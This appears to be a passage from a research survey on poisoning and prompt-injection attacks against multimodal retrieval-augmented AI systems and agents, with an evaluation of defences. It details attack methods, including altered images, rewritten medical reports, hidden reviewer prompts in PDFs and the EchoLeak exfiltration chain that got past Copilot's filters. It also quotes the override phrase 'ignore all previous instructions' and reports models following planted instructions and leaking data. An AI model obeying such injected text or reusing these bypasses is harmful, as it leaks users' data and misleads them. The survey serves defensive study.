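Even these rates are probably too high. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer appeared anywhere in the false caption, and a caption about the right subject will share words with many answers. With SigLIP and BLIP-2 on WebQA, the system retrieved the false caption for only 11.4% of questions, but the attack was counted as successful on 25.4%. The drop in accuracy is better evidence. With CLIP and LLaVA on WebQA, accuracy fell from 38.3% to 7.9%.

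Ha and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about false captions. In their setup without a reranker, the original picture with a false caption reached the VLM for 43.2% of questions. Only 4.8% of answers matched the attacker's, no more than when the poisoned pair was never retrieved. The pipelines may explain the difference, since Ha's retriever ranked by picture alone, while Edemacu and Shokri's system used captions for retrieval and also gave them to the model as evidence. If so, a false caption is most dangerous in a system that relies on captions at both stages.

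Rewording the questions barely reduced the attack's success (from 40.1% to 37.6% with CLIP and LLaVA on MMQA). Checking whether captions were consistent with their pictures would not have worked either, because the attacker had selected false captions that were about as similar to their pictures as genuine ones. For example, if a caption describes a pump seal accurately except for its pressure rating, the error barely changes a single similarity score for the whole pair.

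### An altered detail and no text

*Vis-Poison* (August 2026) instead changes only the picture. The attacker starts with a genuine photograph that suits the question and alters the detail that answers it. In one of the paper's examples, which uses a photograph of a rooster, a VLM attends mostly to the whole bird when describing the picture for the index, but focuses on the foot when asked "How many toes does a rooster have?" Changing the toes therefore affects the answer but leaves the description much the same.

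The unedited part of the picture meets the retrieval condition, and the altered detail meets the generation condition. The attack adds no caption or pixel noise tuned to a particular model, unlike the gradient attacks on page images. The process uses two models:

1. Gemma 4-31B chooses a wrong answer and writes instructions for the smallest edit that would make it look right.
2. An image editor, FLUX.2, makes the change.
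3. Gemma checks whether the new picture clearly supports the wrong answer.

A single attempt produced an acceptable picture for 73% of the questions. The researchers tested 1,260 of these pictures in collections of up to 30,000 ordinary photographs. Some systems searched captions written by a vision-language model, and others compared the question with the pictures directly. All passed only the retrieved picture to the answering model. In the largest collections, the full attack succeeded on 40% to 65% of questions across six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates exclude questions whose picture failed Gemma's check.

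Even when the models could answer correctly without any picture, the altered one led them to the false answer 62.4% of the time, so a lack of knowledge was not the only cause of their errors. Once the model had the picture, changes of colour succeeded 86.9% of the time, changes to signs 78.6%, changes in the number of objects 58.0% and changes in layout 53.9%.

The researchers also tested whether retrieving more pictures would weaken the attack. In 180 cases where the altered picture ranked first, they gave the models the top three pictures instead of one. The attack's average success rate fell from 70.6% to 63.1%. The other two pictures came from a general photograph collection, so they were unlikely to show the same subject. A better test of this defence would include genuine pictures of the same subject, such as two real photographs of roosters alongside the altered one. The collections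 apparently didn't contain the original photographs either, which could have ranked first instead of the altered ones.

Filters caught few of the altered pictures. TruFor, which detects image forgeries, blocked 3.9% of 180 pictures. A text check, which looked for malicious instructions in the generated captions and compared their claims with the web, blocked 22.8%. The same check blocked every sample of PoisonedEye, an earlier attack that, according to *Vis-Poison*, puts instructions in the text. It also often blocked pairs made by the methods of Zou and Ha, in which the false claims are written out.

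### Medical reports that are wrong but plausible

A medical system may retrieve earlier cases by comparing a patient's scan with stored scans, then give a VLM the reports on the most similar ones. An attacker is unlikely to know future patients' scans, so *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, May 2026) uses the typical patterns in the collection as targets.

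Chest X-rays look much alike, so their embeddings form dense groups. The attacker needs a sample of similar images, which the program sorts into 40 groups. It then takes one scan for each group and changes its pixels by at most 16 brightness levels to move the scan's embedding towards the group's centre. These 40 poisoned items made up less than 1% of each collection. In one example, a scan reached the top five results for 5% of queries after these changes, up from 0.01%.

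The false information is in the reports. An obvious error may conflict with what a model knows about medicine, and the model may then correct it. Yang and colleagues instead had GPT-5 rewrite the reports in areas where doctors themselves can disagree:

- **Severity:** "acute" becomes "chronic", or an unremarkable finding becomes a "suspicious density".
- **Diagnosis:** the report names another disease that looks similar on the scan and is about equally common, such as pulmonary oedema instead of viral pneumonia.
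- **Advice:** an immediate CT scan becomes a follow-up in six months, or a harmless finding gains the warning that doctors "cannot rule out malignancy".

The researchers tested how well five models answered questions about X-rays, wrote X-ray reports and classified tissue samples. On average, the attack reduced performance by 8.78% compared with clean retrieval. The table gives some results for GPT-5, which has since been replaced, when the system retrieved one item. In the two accuracy tests, a score of 0% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. The report score measures how well the reports agree with the facts.

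| Test | No retrieval | Clean retrieval | Attacked, CLIP retriever | Attacked, only where a poisoned item was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (MIMIC-CXR) | 74.7% | 81.2% | 70.3% | 44.4% |
| Factual consistency of reports (IU-XRay) | 61.1% | 84.9% | 76.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue classification (MHIST) | 31.4% | 69.2% | 48.9% | 30.0% |

On the multiple-choice questions, the attacked system did worse than GPT-5 without retrieval. In the last column, the effect appears much larger once a poisoned item gets through, though those questions may also have been harder. The clean scores are averages across retrievers, so the comparison with CLIP is approximate. All these measures show a loss of quality, not how often a model repeated the planted diagnosis or advice.

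Yang and colleagues tested three filters that remove items before retrieval. Two look for unusual groups of images or texts, and the third rejects scans that don't match their reports. The filters hardly changed how often poisoned items were retrieved, because the altered scans resembled typical ones and still matched their rewritten reports.

### From photographs to business documents

None of these studies used invoices, contracts or charts. Their questions are mostly about things visible in a photograph or scan, and many of their retrievers are from the same generation as CLIP. The attack that targets all questions is the least likely to work on business documents, since such attacks largely failed against ColPali and GME in tests by Shereen and colleagues.

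The results apply more directly to catalogues, property listings and insurance claims, which do consist of photographs with captions. A supplier is often the only source of pictures of its own products. If Harrow submits a genuine photograph of its seal with a false pressure rating, the catalogue may have no other entry to contradict it. Some of the experiments favoured the attacker because poisoned items faced little competition from genuine ones, but that condition would be realistic in such a catalogue.

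Whether an altered figure in a PDF can plant a false answer depends on what the system keeps of the figure. Suppose Harrow changes the number on a pressure gauge in a product photograph, and a VLM describes the figure during ingestion as "a pump with a pressure gauge". If the system later passes the picture to the answering model, that model can read the altered number. If it passes only the description, the number is lost and the attack fails, but the system also can't use the figure to answer legitimate questions about the pressure.

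Changing a sign is the edit in *Vis-Poison* most like changing a printed number, and it succeeded more often than most other edits. But a sign in a photograph may be the only evidence for an answer, whereas an invoice usually repeats its amounts in line items and totals. If a supplier changed one price, the line items would no longer add up to the total unless the supplier changed that too.

The rewording in the medical study could work on any document that records a judgement. An inspection report might describe the wear on a photographed seal as "moderate" or "severe", and the photograph may not show which is right. A supplier trying to avoid a warranty claim would need to change only that word.

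## What can an attacker gain once the content is retrieved?

At the least, the attacker makes the system answer one question wrongly. At worst, the system sends confidential data to a stranger or takes an action the user didn't request. The outcome depends largely on what the system can access and do. An assistant that only answers questions can misreport a Harrow invoice, while one that can also approve payments may lose the company money before anyone reads the answer.

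| Consequence | Example with Harrow Pumps | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False answer | The assistant reports a price that isn't on the page | Experiments and demonstrations on live products |
| Refused answer | The assistant won't answer questions about a contract | Experiments |
| Biased decision | The assistant ranks Harrow's bid first | Real attempts, with effects measured in experiments |
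| Leaked data | The assistant sends Harrow a rival's quotation | Demonstrations on live products |
| Unauthorised action | The assistant approves a disputed bill | Demonstrations and experiments |

### False and refused answers

Most of the evidence for false answers comes from experiments such as those of Zou, Liu and Ming, and Li, but live products have also repeated planted claims. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, recalls that the researcher Arvind Narayanan used hidden text on a personal web page in March 2023 to make Microsoft's Bing assistant give false information. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, mentions a similar case in which Mark Riedl got Bing to describe him as an expert on time travel. Both demonstrations were harmless and used web pages rather than uploaded files.

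A refusal to answer one question usually does less harm than a false answer because the user notices the refusal. But an attack that causes the system to refuse every question makes it unusable. Ha and Shereen both tried to do this with a single poisoned item and succeeded mainly against older retrievers such as CLIP.

### Hidden instructions to reviewers

The best-documented attempts to bias a decision come from academic publishing. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions in their manuscripts for any AI model that might review them. *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Nikkei found 17 such papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that Nature then independently found 18, whose authors claimed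 affiliations with 44 institutions in 11 countries. The researchers made the text white or microscopic, two of the simplest ways to hide it in a PDF.

Lin also found instructions in 18 manuscripts. Ten asked only for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two asked for both. The other three outlined the whole review, including strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another. The blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* traces the idea to a tweet in November 2024 and a paper by Ye and colleagues in December, both meant to expose the weakness.

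The true number is probably higher. An author could hide an instruction in the version sent to a journal and remove it before posting the paper publicly, so Lin's search would find only the instructions that authors neglected to remove.

One author planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended the instruction as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin finds this defence unconvincing because a harmless instruction would be enough to reveal the use of AI, but the hidden instructions all favoured the author. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) took a similar view in a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025). It called such instructions misconduct even if the reviewer was forbidden to use AI, just as offering a bribe is wrong even if the reviewer is not allowed to accept it.

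Job applicants have also hidden text in their résumés, which Lin and Schneier both describe as a forerunner of the manuscript prompts. Lin gives no figures on how many applicants did this or whether it helped them. Results from peer review are a poor guide to the effect on hiring, because a screening system may rank applicants against one another instead of writing a separate assessment of each.

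### Whether the instructions change a review

When a reviewer gives a manuscript to a chatbot, hidden text in the manuscript only has to change what the model writes. It doesn't have to be retrieved first, because the reviewer has already chosen the document.

Tests of hidden instructions in papers reviewed by AI have produced mixed results. Lin reports that Ye and colleagues raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in a small test in *Publish to Perish* (2025), an instruction like those found in real papers had no clear effect on GPT-4o. The model's reviews still included weaknesses, though the instruction said to leave them out, and its ratings were very high even without the hidden text.

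*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) examines about 1,000 LLM-generated reviews of papers submitted to a 2024 conference. Simple injected instructions raised the rate of acceptance scores to as much as 100%, but many models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without them, so the instructions could add at most five percentage points for those models. An author gains more if the model would otherwise be critical or if the reviewer relies on the exact score.

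The hidden instructions made no difference when Lin explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments, so their effect also depends on the reviewer's request. The attack in *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted peer review, adds cues that suggest a change of topic and improves the instruction over several rounds.

None of these tests shows that a hidden instruction got a real paper accepted, but the opportunity is growing. Lin cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in reviews for AI conferences. AAAI-26, a large conference, gave every submission an official AI review alongside the human ones. These reviews contain no scores, but the system that writes them reads every manuscript, including any with hidden text.

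### Conferences use the same method

In 2026, ICML's organisers used hidden instructions against reviewers. They assigned each reviewer to a policy that either banned language models or allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) compiled 170,000 phrases to check compliance. They randomly chose two for each paper and hid an instruction in its PDF that told a language model to include both in its review. The chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review was very unlikely to contain both by accident. A person also checked every match, in case the reviewer had merely mentioned the hidden text.

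The organisers found 795 reviews that broke the ban, about 1% of all reviews, written by 506 people. They removed the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions. Each submission had a designated "reciprocal reviewer", and the organisers rejected the paper if that person had written one of these reviews.

These 795 reviews are strong evidence from outside the laboratory that instructions hidden in PDFs can change what models write. They probably represent only part of the AI use, because the method was publicly known for most of the review period and caught mainly people who copied the model's output directly into their reviews. In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, the instructions worked more than 80% of the time on most models. But inserting two phrases is easier than changing a verdict, and a model might insert them while ignoring an instruction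 to praise the paper.

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 submissions. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how they misled one reviewer, the computer scientist Sören Auer. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents for reviewing, which made some of the hidden text visible. He thought the first paper's authors had put it there and rejected the paper, then withdrew his objection when he found similar text in a second one.

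Auer argues that traps damage the trust between organisers and reviewers, but Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, reports overwhelming support from researchers tired of reviews copied from AI. Traps also complicate document security, because a scanner that looks for invisible text, like the one Liu and Ming built, will find it whether an author or an organiser put it there.

### EchoLeak: from an email to a data leak

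EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that retrieves material from an employee's emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, showed that one email from outside the organisation could make Copilot send internal data to the attacker. The account by Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives these steps:

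| Step | What carried the attack | Safeguard bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| An email arrives with instructions that seem meant for its human recipient | Text | A classifier that looks for instructions to an AI model |
| Copilot retrieves the email when the employee asks a question | Text | None |
| Copilot selects sensitive information from its input and adds it to a web address | Text | None |
| Copilot puts a reference to an image at that address in its answer | Text that refers to an image | A filter that removes outside links |
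| The employee's browser automatically requests the image, and a Microsoft service passes the request to the attacker | Image request | A list of sites from which the page may load images |

The attack used the image only to send out the stolen information, which was contained in the address the browser requested. The request alone was enough, so the attacker didn't need to supply a picture, and Copilot didn't read any instructions from one. The link filter missed the address because Copilot wrote it in a less common format. The list of permitted sites didn't block the request because it included a Microsoft service that would fetch addresses on other sites.

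The attacker also had to get the system to retrieve the instructions. The researchers wrote a long email that repeated them under many headings, such as staff induction and leave, a technique Ravia calls "RAG spraying". When a system splits such an email into passages, each one resembles a different set of likely questions, so the attacker doesn't need to guess exactly what the employee will ask.

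The researchers had considered a subtler method, making random changes to the letters in a text. These changes can move the text's embedding a long way while leaving the text readable to a language model. With one OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its altered version fell as low as 0.7, less than the similarity between two phrases on unrelated subjects. The researchers didn't use this method because they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used.

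The email also told its supposed recipient never to refer to it, so Copilot did not cite it as a source. An employee who read the answer would have had little reason to suspect the email.

EchoLeak is often called a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click a link, but they did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Copilot could then leak only what was in its input, such as the conversation so far and the documents it had retrieved, not the whole mailbox.

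Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The public report followed on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the official record, which rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. EchoLeak was therefore demonstrated on a real product but is not known to have been used to steal data. Aim Labs had a commercial interest in the finding because it develops protection against such attacks.

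In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) attributes the danger to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious content and a way to send data out. A RAG assistant that indexes both internal files and suppliers' invoices already has the first two. The malicious file's format matters less, since Adam Logue's Excel workbook also put a Copilot user's emails at risk.

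### Copying out a collection through image queries

An attacker can also steal from a knowledge base without adding anything to it. *Walking the Embedding Space*, released in October 2026, describes an attack on systems that take a picture and a short request, retrieve a similar picture from a private collection and answer with an image. For example, a hospital assistant might return a comparable scan.

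*Walking the Embedding Space* (Jica, Verberne and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker can use the service but can't see its models, settings or collection. The attacker knows only the collection's general subject, such as radiology, and gathers some public images on it. The paper also assumes that the service checks typed requests for suspicious instructions but doesn't check pictures, so the attacker types a harmless request and puts the instruction in faint letters on a picture.

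The instruction tells the model to copy the retrieved image. To reach new parts of the collection, the attacker blends a public image I₁ with an image I₂ that the system has already returned:

I′ = α · I₁ + (1 − α) · I₂

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how visible each picture is in the blend. With CLIP and similar encoders, the blend's embedding tends to lie between those of the two originals, so it may retrieve something that neither original would. The program raises I₂'s score if the answer is new and lowers it if the answer duplicates an earlier one. A higher score makes the program more likely to use I₂ again. The program stops when it runs out of useful images or reaches its query limit.

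The researchers built their own systems, each retrieving one image per query. The following results come from 2,500 queries answered by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image Preview.

| Collection | Stored images | Different images retrieved | Copied, by matching features | Copied, by matching pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology images | 79,793 | 909 (1.1%) | 593 | 264 |
| Scanned documents | 10,537 | 1,043 (9.9%) | 566 | 318 |
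| General web pictures | 14,154 | 631 (4.5%) | 416 | 98 |

The attack retrieved up to 5.6 times as many different images as a method that used the public images alone. Its last 500 queries found only a fifth to a third as many new images as the first 500. The attacker doesn't need a large set of public images, since most of the benefit came from the first 50 to 200.

The number of useful copies is less certain. The feature test, which compares local details, also matched 5.2% to 12.7% of unrelated pairs (elsewhere the paper gives this as one to two in ten). Gemini also sometimes copied the attacker's picture instead of the retrieved one. For the scanned documents, 613 outputs matched the attacker's picture by the feature test, and 566 matched the retrieved page. Some outputs count as both, because the attacker's picture may include an earlier copy from the collection and so can resemble the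 retrieved page.

A copied page may also be unreadable. Lumina-MultiImage, the other model tested, kept the layout of documents but turned their text into illegible noise, so its copy of a contract would be of little use to an attacker who wants the prices.

In a shorter test, putting the instruction in the picture worked almost as well as putting it in the typed request. The system copied 585 different images the first way and 607 the second. Jica and colleagues did not run either version against a detector, so the test doesn't show whether the picture would get past one.

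The researchers also tested no defences, though they discuss several. An operator could use OCR to extract and check the text in incoming pictures, but this works poorly for a document assistant because nearly every legitimate picture is full of text. Blocking answers that closely match a stored image would work regardless of how the instruction arrived, but it would also block users who legitimately want a similar scan. Limiting the number of queries would slow the attack, and software could look for the visible traces of two images in the blended pictures.

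This attack threatens the confidentiality of the collection, whereas poisoning threatens the accuracy of answers. The attacker asks the question and leaves the collection unchanged, rather than planting an item and waiting for someone else's question to retrieve it. Checking files at ingestion can't prevent this, since the stored files are all genuine. Controlling who can view each item matters more. If every user may see every stored page, an assistant that displays its sources could reveal those pages without any hidden instruction.

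### Agents: repeated retrieval and the power to act

An ordinary RAG system searches once and then answers. An agent can search several times, use other software and decide what to do next. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe this as a loop in which the agent chooses each action on the basis of its working memory:

aₜ ~ π(· | Mₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, Mₜ is the working memory, and π is the agent's way of choosing an action. If the action is a search, the result oₜ joins the memory and influences the next choice:

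Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {oₜ}

Repeated searching gives a poisoned item more chances to appear. If each search independently had a 5% chance of retrieving it, ten searches would retrieve it at least once in about 40% of tasks (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real searches within a task are related, so this figure is only illustrative.

The first poisoned item can also influence what the agent searches for next, as the planted Wikipedia article did in the demonstration by Greshake and colleagues. So an attacker can use a short, inconspicuous item to make the agent fetch a longer one that no ordinary question would retrieve.

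Some agents also save notes from earlier tasks and retrieve them later. If an agent records that Harrow's bank details have changed, deleting the false invoice won't delete the note. Mishra and colleagues list such memory poisoning as a risk of agents, along with errors that spread from one tool to the next.

If an AI system can use tools, an attacker may be able to make it take actions as well as give wrong answers. In Trail of Bits' demonstration, for example, Gemini CLI sent an email. Success rates in experiments range from a few per cent, in Zhao's tests on web agents, to more than half, in Feng and Pan's tests of whether vector-database agents could be made to run code. The experiments used different agents, instructions and goals, so neither result predicts how often a commercial agent would follow malicious instructions in an invoice.

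An attacker can cause an unauthorised payment without planting an instruction. If an agent is allowed to pay invoices and the extractor reads 4,500.00 where the page shows 1,500.00, the agent could overpay Harrow by 3,000.00 while following its orders exactly. A clerk who had to approve the payment could catch the error, but only if the approval screen showed the original page beside the extracted amount.

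## Which defences work, and against what?

Defences can find most instructions hidden in a PDF's text and remove most of those that reach a model. False figures and doctored page images are harder to stop because they contain no suspicious wording. The best results tend to come from tests in which the attacker took no account of the defence. Adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design their attacks to get past it, have already defeated several defences.

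### Finding hidden instructions before indexing

One way to find hidden text is to compare what an extractor reads with what the page shows. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a tool that makes this comparison only where the extracted text resembles an instruction to a model:

1. The tool splits the extracted text into blocks and uses embeddings to compare them with ten typical phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions" and "this candidate is well qualified".
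2. If part of a block resembles one of the phrases, the tool renders the small region of the page that the block occupies and reads it by OCR.
3. The tool lists the words that the extractor returned but OCR did not. If they overlap with the suspicious phrase, it reports a hidden instruction.

This works for white text, tiny text, text under a picture and text beyond the page edge, since OCR should read none of them. But Tesseract, the OCR engine Murray used, could read letters too faint for people to see, just one brightness step darker than a white page, so PhantomLint blurs faint areas before running OCR.

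PhantomLint found the instruction in all 26 of Murray's test files and in all 113 real documents with hidden instructions, including 65 CVs and 42 research preprints. It raised no alarm on six documents that displayed such instructions openly. Among 3,257 papers accepted by ICML in 2025, it raised three false alarms (0.09%), all caused by OCR errors. The conference's organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, so either the authors had removed them from the final versions or the tool missed them.

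PhantomLint's result on real documents is less impressive than it looks because, apart from 17 manuscripts already known from Lin's work, Murray found the documents by searching the web for phrases very like those on the tool's list. The test therefore shows that PhantomLint recognises common wording. An attacker can read the public list and write something different, but Murray did not test whether the tool would detect that.

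PhantomLint would also miss the false total on the Harrow invoice. The figure 4,500.00 resembles none of the ten phrases, so the tool would not compare it with the page. Even if it did, it ignores numbers when it looks for differences. Murray's only test with an altered font used one that displayed every character as a blank, not one that swapped characters.

*CrackedPDFs*, released in July 2026, instead checks the PDF's structure for signs of hidden content. Its dataset contains 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of which have a hidden instruction. Many of the harmless files are matched to an attack file made from the same original, so that a detector can't succeed just by recognising traces of the software that produced them.

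The main detector combines the extracted words with structural features, such as how much text is off the page, tiny or drawn invisibly. On 2,919 test files, it caught 971 of 973 attacks and flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files (4.0%). Judging by its reported accuracy on the matched pairs, nearly all these false alarms came from the harmless files in those pairs, about 8% of which it flagged. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta that reads only the extracted text, caught 25% of the attacks. Detectors that used only structure also did poorly, so combining text and structure matters.

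A simple word-frequency detector got a perfect score, partly by recognising phrases that the researchers' software had put in the attack files. The researchers discounted this result and removed the known phrases before testing the main detector. The main detector did much worse on some hiding methods left out of its training. On acrostics, in which the initial letters spell out a message, it rated the attack file as more suspicious than its harmless partner only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

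Among 10,000 harmless files, PhantomLint would wrongly flag about 9 and the *CrackedPDFs* detector about 400, though these false-alarm rates come from different kinds of document. PhantomLint is slow: at 68 seconds per research paper on a 2021 laptop, it would need almost eight days for 10,000 papers. Neither study tested scanned pages, adaptive attackers or false facts.

### Cleaning text and requiring citations

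Some hidden text is easier to remove than to detect. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, tested three defences on OpenRAG-Soc, a benchmark of 6,200 pages that resemble social-media posts:

- **Sanitising** removes hidden and off-screen parts of a page, along with risky attributes.
- **Unicode normalisation** replaces look-alike characters with standard ones. Guo and Wei also strip out zero-width characters, which have no visible shape.
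- **Citation-gated answering** makes the model cite a retrieved passage in every sentence. The system regenerates any sentence without a citation.

Telling models in the prompt not to follow any instructions in the retrieved text evidently isn't enough to stop them from doing so. The table shows how often they followed a planted instruction despite this warning.

| Where the instruction was | No defence | Sanitised | Normalised | All three defences |
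|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden part of the page | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alternative text of a picture | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Sanitising and normalisation work on different hiding places, so one can't replace the other. Guo and Wei give no overall figure for the citation rule alone, but the other two defences had little effect on attacks through screen-reader labels, so the rule probably accounts for most of the fall from 9.6% to 5.1%. It also reduced the success of visible instructions by 78%, which a sanitiser doesn't remove.

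The three defences combined still worked fairly well against instructions reworded to evade them. On 2,350 real web pages, the reworded instructions succeeded 28.9% of the time without a defence and 5.4% with all three, compared with 22.7% and 4.3% for the original wording. Sanitising added only about 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of one second, and together with normalisation it reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points.

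These results apply only partly to PDFs and Office files. The benchmark includes about 200 PDF and SVG pages, but Guo and Wei report no separate result for them and did not test OCR. NFKC, the form of normalisation they used, can also corrupt numbers because it turns superscript digits into ordinary ones, so a price of 85.00 with footnote 1 becomes 85.001. The citation rule does not protect against a false price in the index, because the model can cite that price accurately.

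### Rendering the page or extracting its text

An operator can avoid attacks on a PDF's text layer by rendering every page as an image and reading that instead. This probably explains why none of Liu and Ming's 25 mechanisms worked in Gemini's web chat until the file became too long. But the system then depends on pixels, which an attacker can also alter.

| Method of ingestion | Attacks it avoids | Attacks it leaves | Main cost |
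|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the text only | Instructions in pictures, resizing tricks, altered pixels | False text layers, hidden text, changed reading order | Loses pictures and scans |
| Render and read every page | Text that only an extractor sees | Faint instructions, resizing tricks, altered pixels | Slower, with reading errors |
| Use both and compare them | Attacks that change only one version | Anything that both versions contain, such as a false price printed on the page | Both sets of costs, plus false alarms |

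OCR errors make it hard to detect tampering by comparing a PDF's embedded text with OCR output from the rendered page. If the OCR engine misreads one character in a thousand, an untampered page of 3,000 characters will have three differences on average, and about 95% of such pages will have at least one. A check that allows no differences would therefore flag almost every page, while one that allows three would let through an invoice with a single changed digit, such as 4,500.00 instead of 1,500.00.

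PhantomLint avoids this problem by comparing only text that resembles an instruction, so it misses false facts. Liu and Ming's scanner first looks for suspicious structures, then runs the slow comparison only on the files it flags. Prism determines what an Office file displays from the file itself and uses OCR-like reading only when the layout is unclear.

An operator who knows which details matter in a document could have the system compare only those, though none of these studies tested this. For an invoice, the system could compare the total, the due date and the bank details, and send any difference to a clerk. If these fields contain 50 characters, the same error rate would produce a false alarm on about 5% of invoices. This wouldn't work for a general collection, where nobody knows in advance which details people will ask about.

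Comparing a PDF's text layer with the parser's output might also catch some pixel attacks. Han and colleagues' watermark made a parser skip much of the page, but it wouldn't alter the text layer of a typed PDF, so the missing text would show up as a difference. The comparison wouldn't show which version was wrong, however, and a scan normally has no independent text layer to compare.

### Looking for hubs in the index

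Once an item is in the index, a defender can look at how often the system retrieves it. A hub stands out because it appears in the results for many unrelated questions. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, describe an open-source scanner that runs thousands of sample queries and counts how often each item reaches the top 20, with more weight for higher places. It then calculates

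z(d) = (h(d) − median of h) / MAD

Here h(d) is how often the scanner retrieved item d. MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how far items typically lie from the median. A few extreme hubs would distort an average much more than a median. The scanner also checks whether the queries that retrieve an item cover many subjects, and whether the item keeps its place when the queries change slightly.

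Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each of two collections of about 5,000 photographs, using CLIP embeddings. Nine of the ten highest-scoring items were hubs, and all ten hubs were in the top 20. In a financial text collection with five hubs, the hubs had the five highest scores.

Hubs aimed at a single subject were harder to find. When the collection also held 15 harmless hubs, a scan of the ten highest-scoring items found none of the ten malicious ones. The scan found all ten when the sample queries were limited to the targeted subject. Operators don't know in advance which subject an attacker will target, so they would have to scan each subject separately.

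The scanner also ran on a million ordinary web passages, and none scored above 10. The planted hubs had scored between 13 and 17, but they were in smaller collections, so these results don't show what a hub would score among a million passages.

A periodic scan leaves time for a hub to do harm before the scanner finds it. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, therefore test each document before it enters the index. Their admission gate, published in June, uses a fixed set of M sample queries, called sentinels:

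h(d) = (1/M) Σⱼ 1[d · qⱼ > τⱼ]

qⱼ is the embedding of a sentinel query, and τⱼ is the similarity score of the tenth-best document for that query. The term in square brackets counts as 1 if the new document would enter the top ten, and as 0 otherwise. So h(d) is the share of sentinel queries for which the system would retrieve the document. In the main test, with 5,571 sentinels, the gate held back any document that would enter the results for about four of them.

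At Pathak and Sharma's main setting, the gate caught every hub they built directly as an embedding. Over five runs, it caught an average of 91% of hubs written as text, with a low of 79%. It wrongly held back about 1% of ordinary documents and added about 3% to the indexing time per document.

But the gate also held back 86% of naturally popular documents. In a company, these might include the staff handbook or the standard contract terms, which the assistant should retrieve often. The count can't distinguish a popular document from a malicious hub, so someone would have to approve popular documents based on their source.

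Subject-by-subject checks added nothing in Pathak and Sharma's main tests, which seems to contradict Habler's result. The results differ partly because the studies counted different things. In Habler's test, the malicious hubs scored high, but harmless hubs scored higher and filled the ten places on the list. A gate with a fixed threshold has no limit on how many hubs it can flag. But hubs aimed at a tightly focused set of COVID-19 papers, for which the researchers had only 50 queries, could get past both versions of the gate.

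### Ten ordinary documents instead of one hub

In *Coverage Is Not Containment* (August 2026), Pathak and Sharma showed how to defeat their own gate. The attacker adds ten documents that each repeat the target question's wording and then make the same false claim. Each document is relevant to only one question, so it isn't a hub and the gate admits it. Together they fill all ten places in that question's results.

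Drawing on a collection of 100,000 documents, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the planted claim for 88% of the target questions, and for none of them without the attack. The claim was a made-up code, which may be easier to plant than a statement that conflicts with what the model learned in training. A filter for unnatural wording flagged none of the documents containing the claim, because they were fluently written.

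Pathak and Sharma argue that better statistics can't solve the problem. Let A be the range of batches an attacker might add and B the range of batches that honest users add. For any test that sees only the embeddings and the sentinels,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(A, B)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if attack batches and honest batches look the same and 1 if they never overlap. When TV is close to 0, the test rejects about the same share of honest uploads as of attacks, however strict it is. Pathak and Sharma's best classifier caught 4.2% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

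This figure depends on which honest uploads the attacks are compared with. The same classifier perfectly separated attacks from batches of ordinary documents. It failed only when the researchers had moved the honest batches' embeddings into the same thinly covered regions that the attacker used. How much this limits the defence in practice therefore depends on how often people upload specialised material that falls in those regions.

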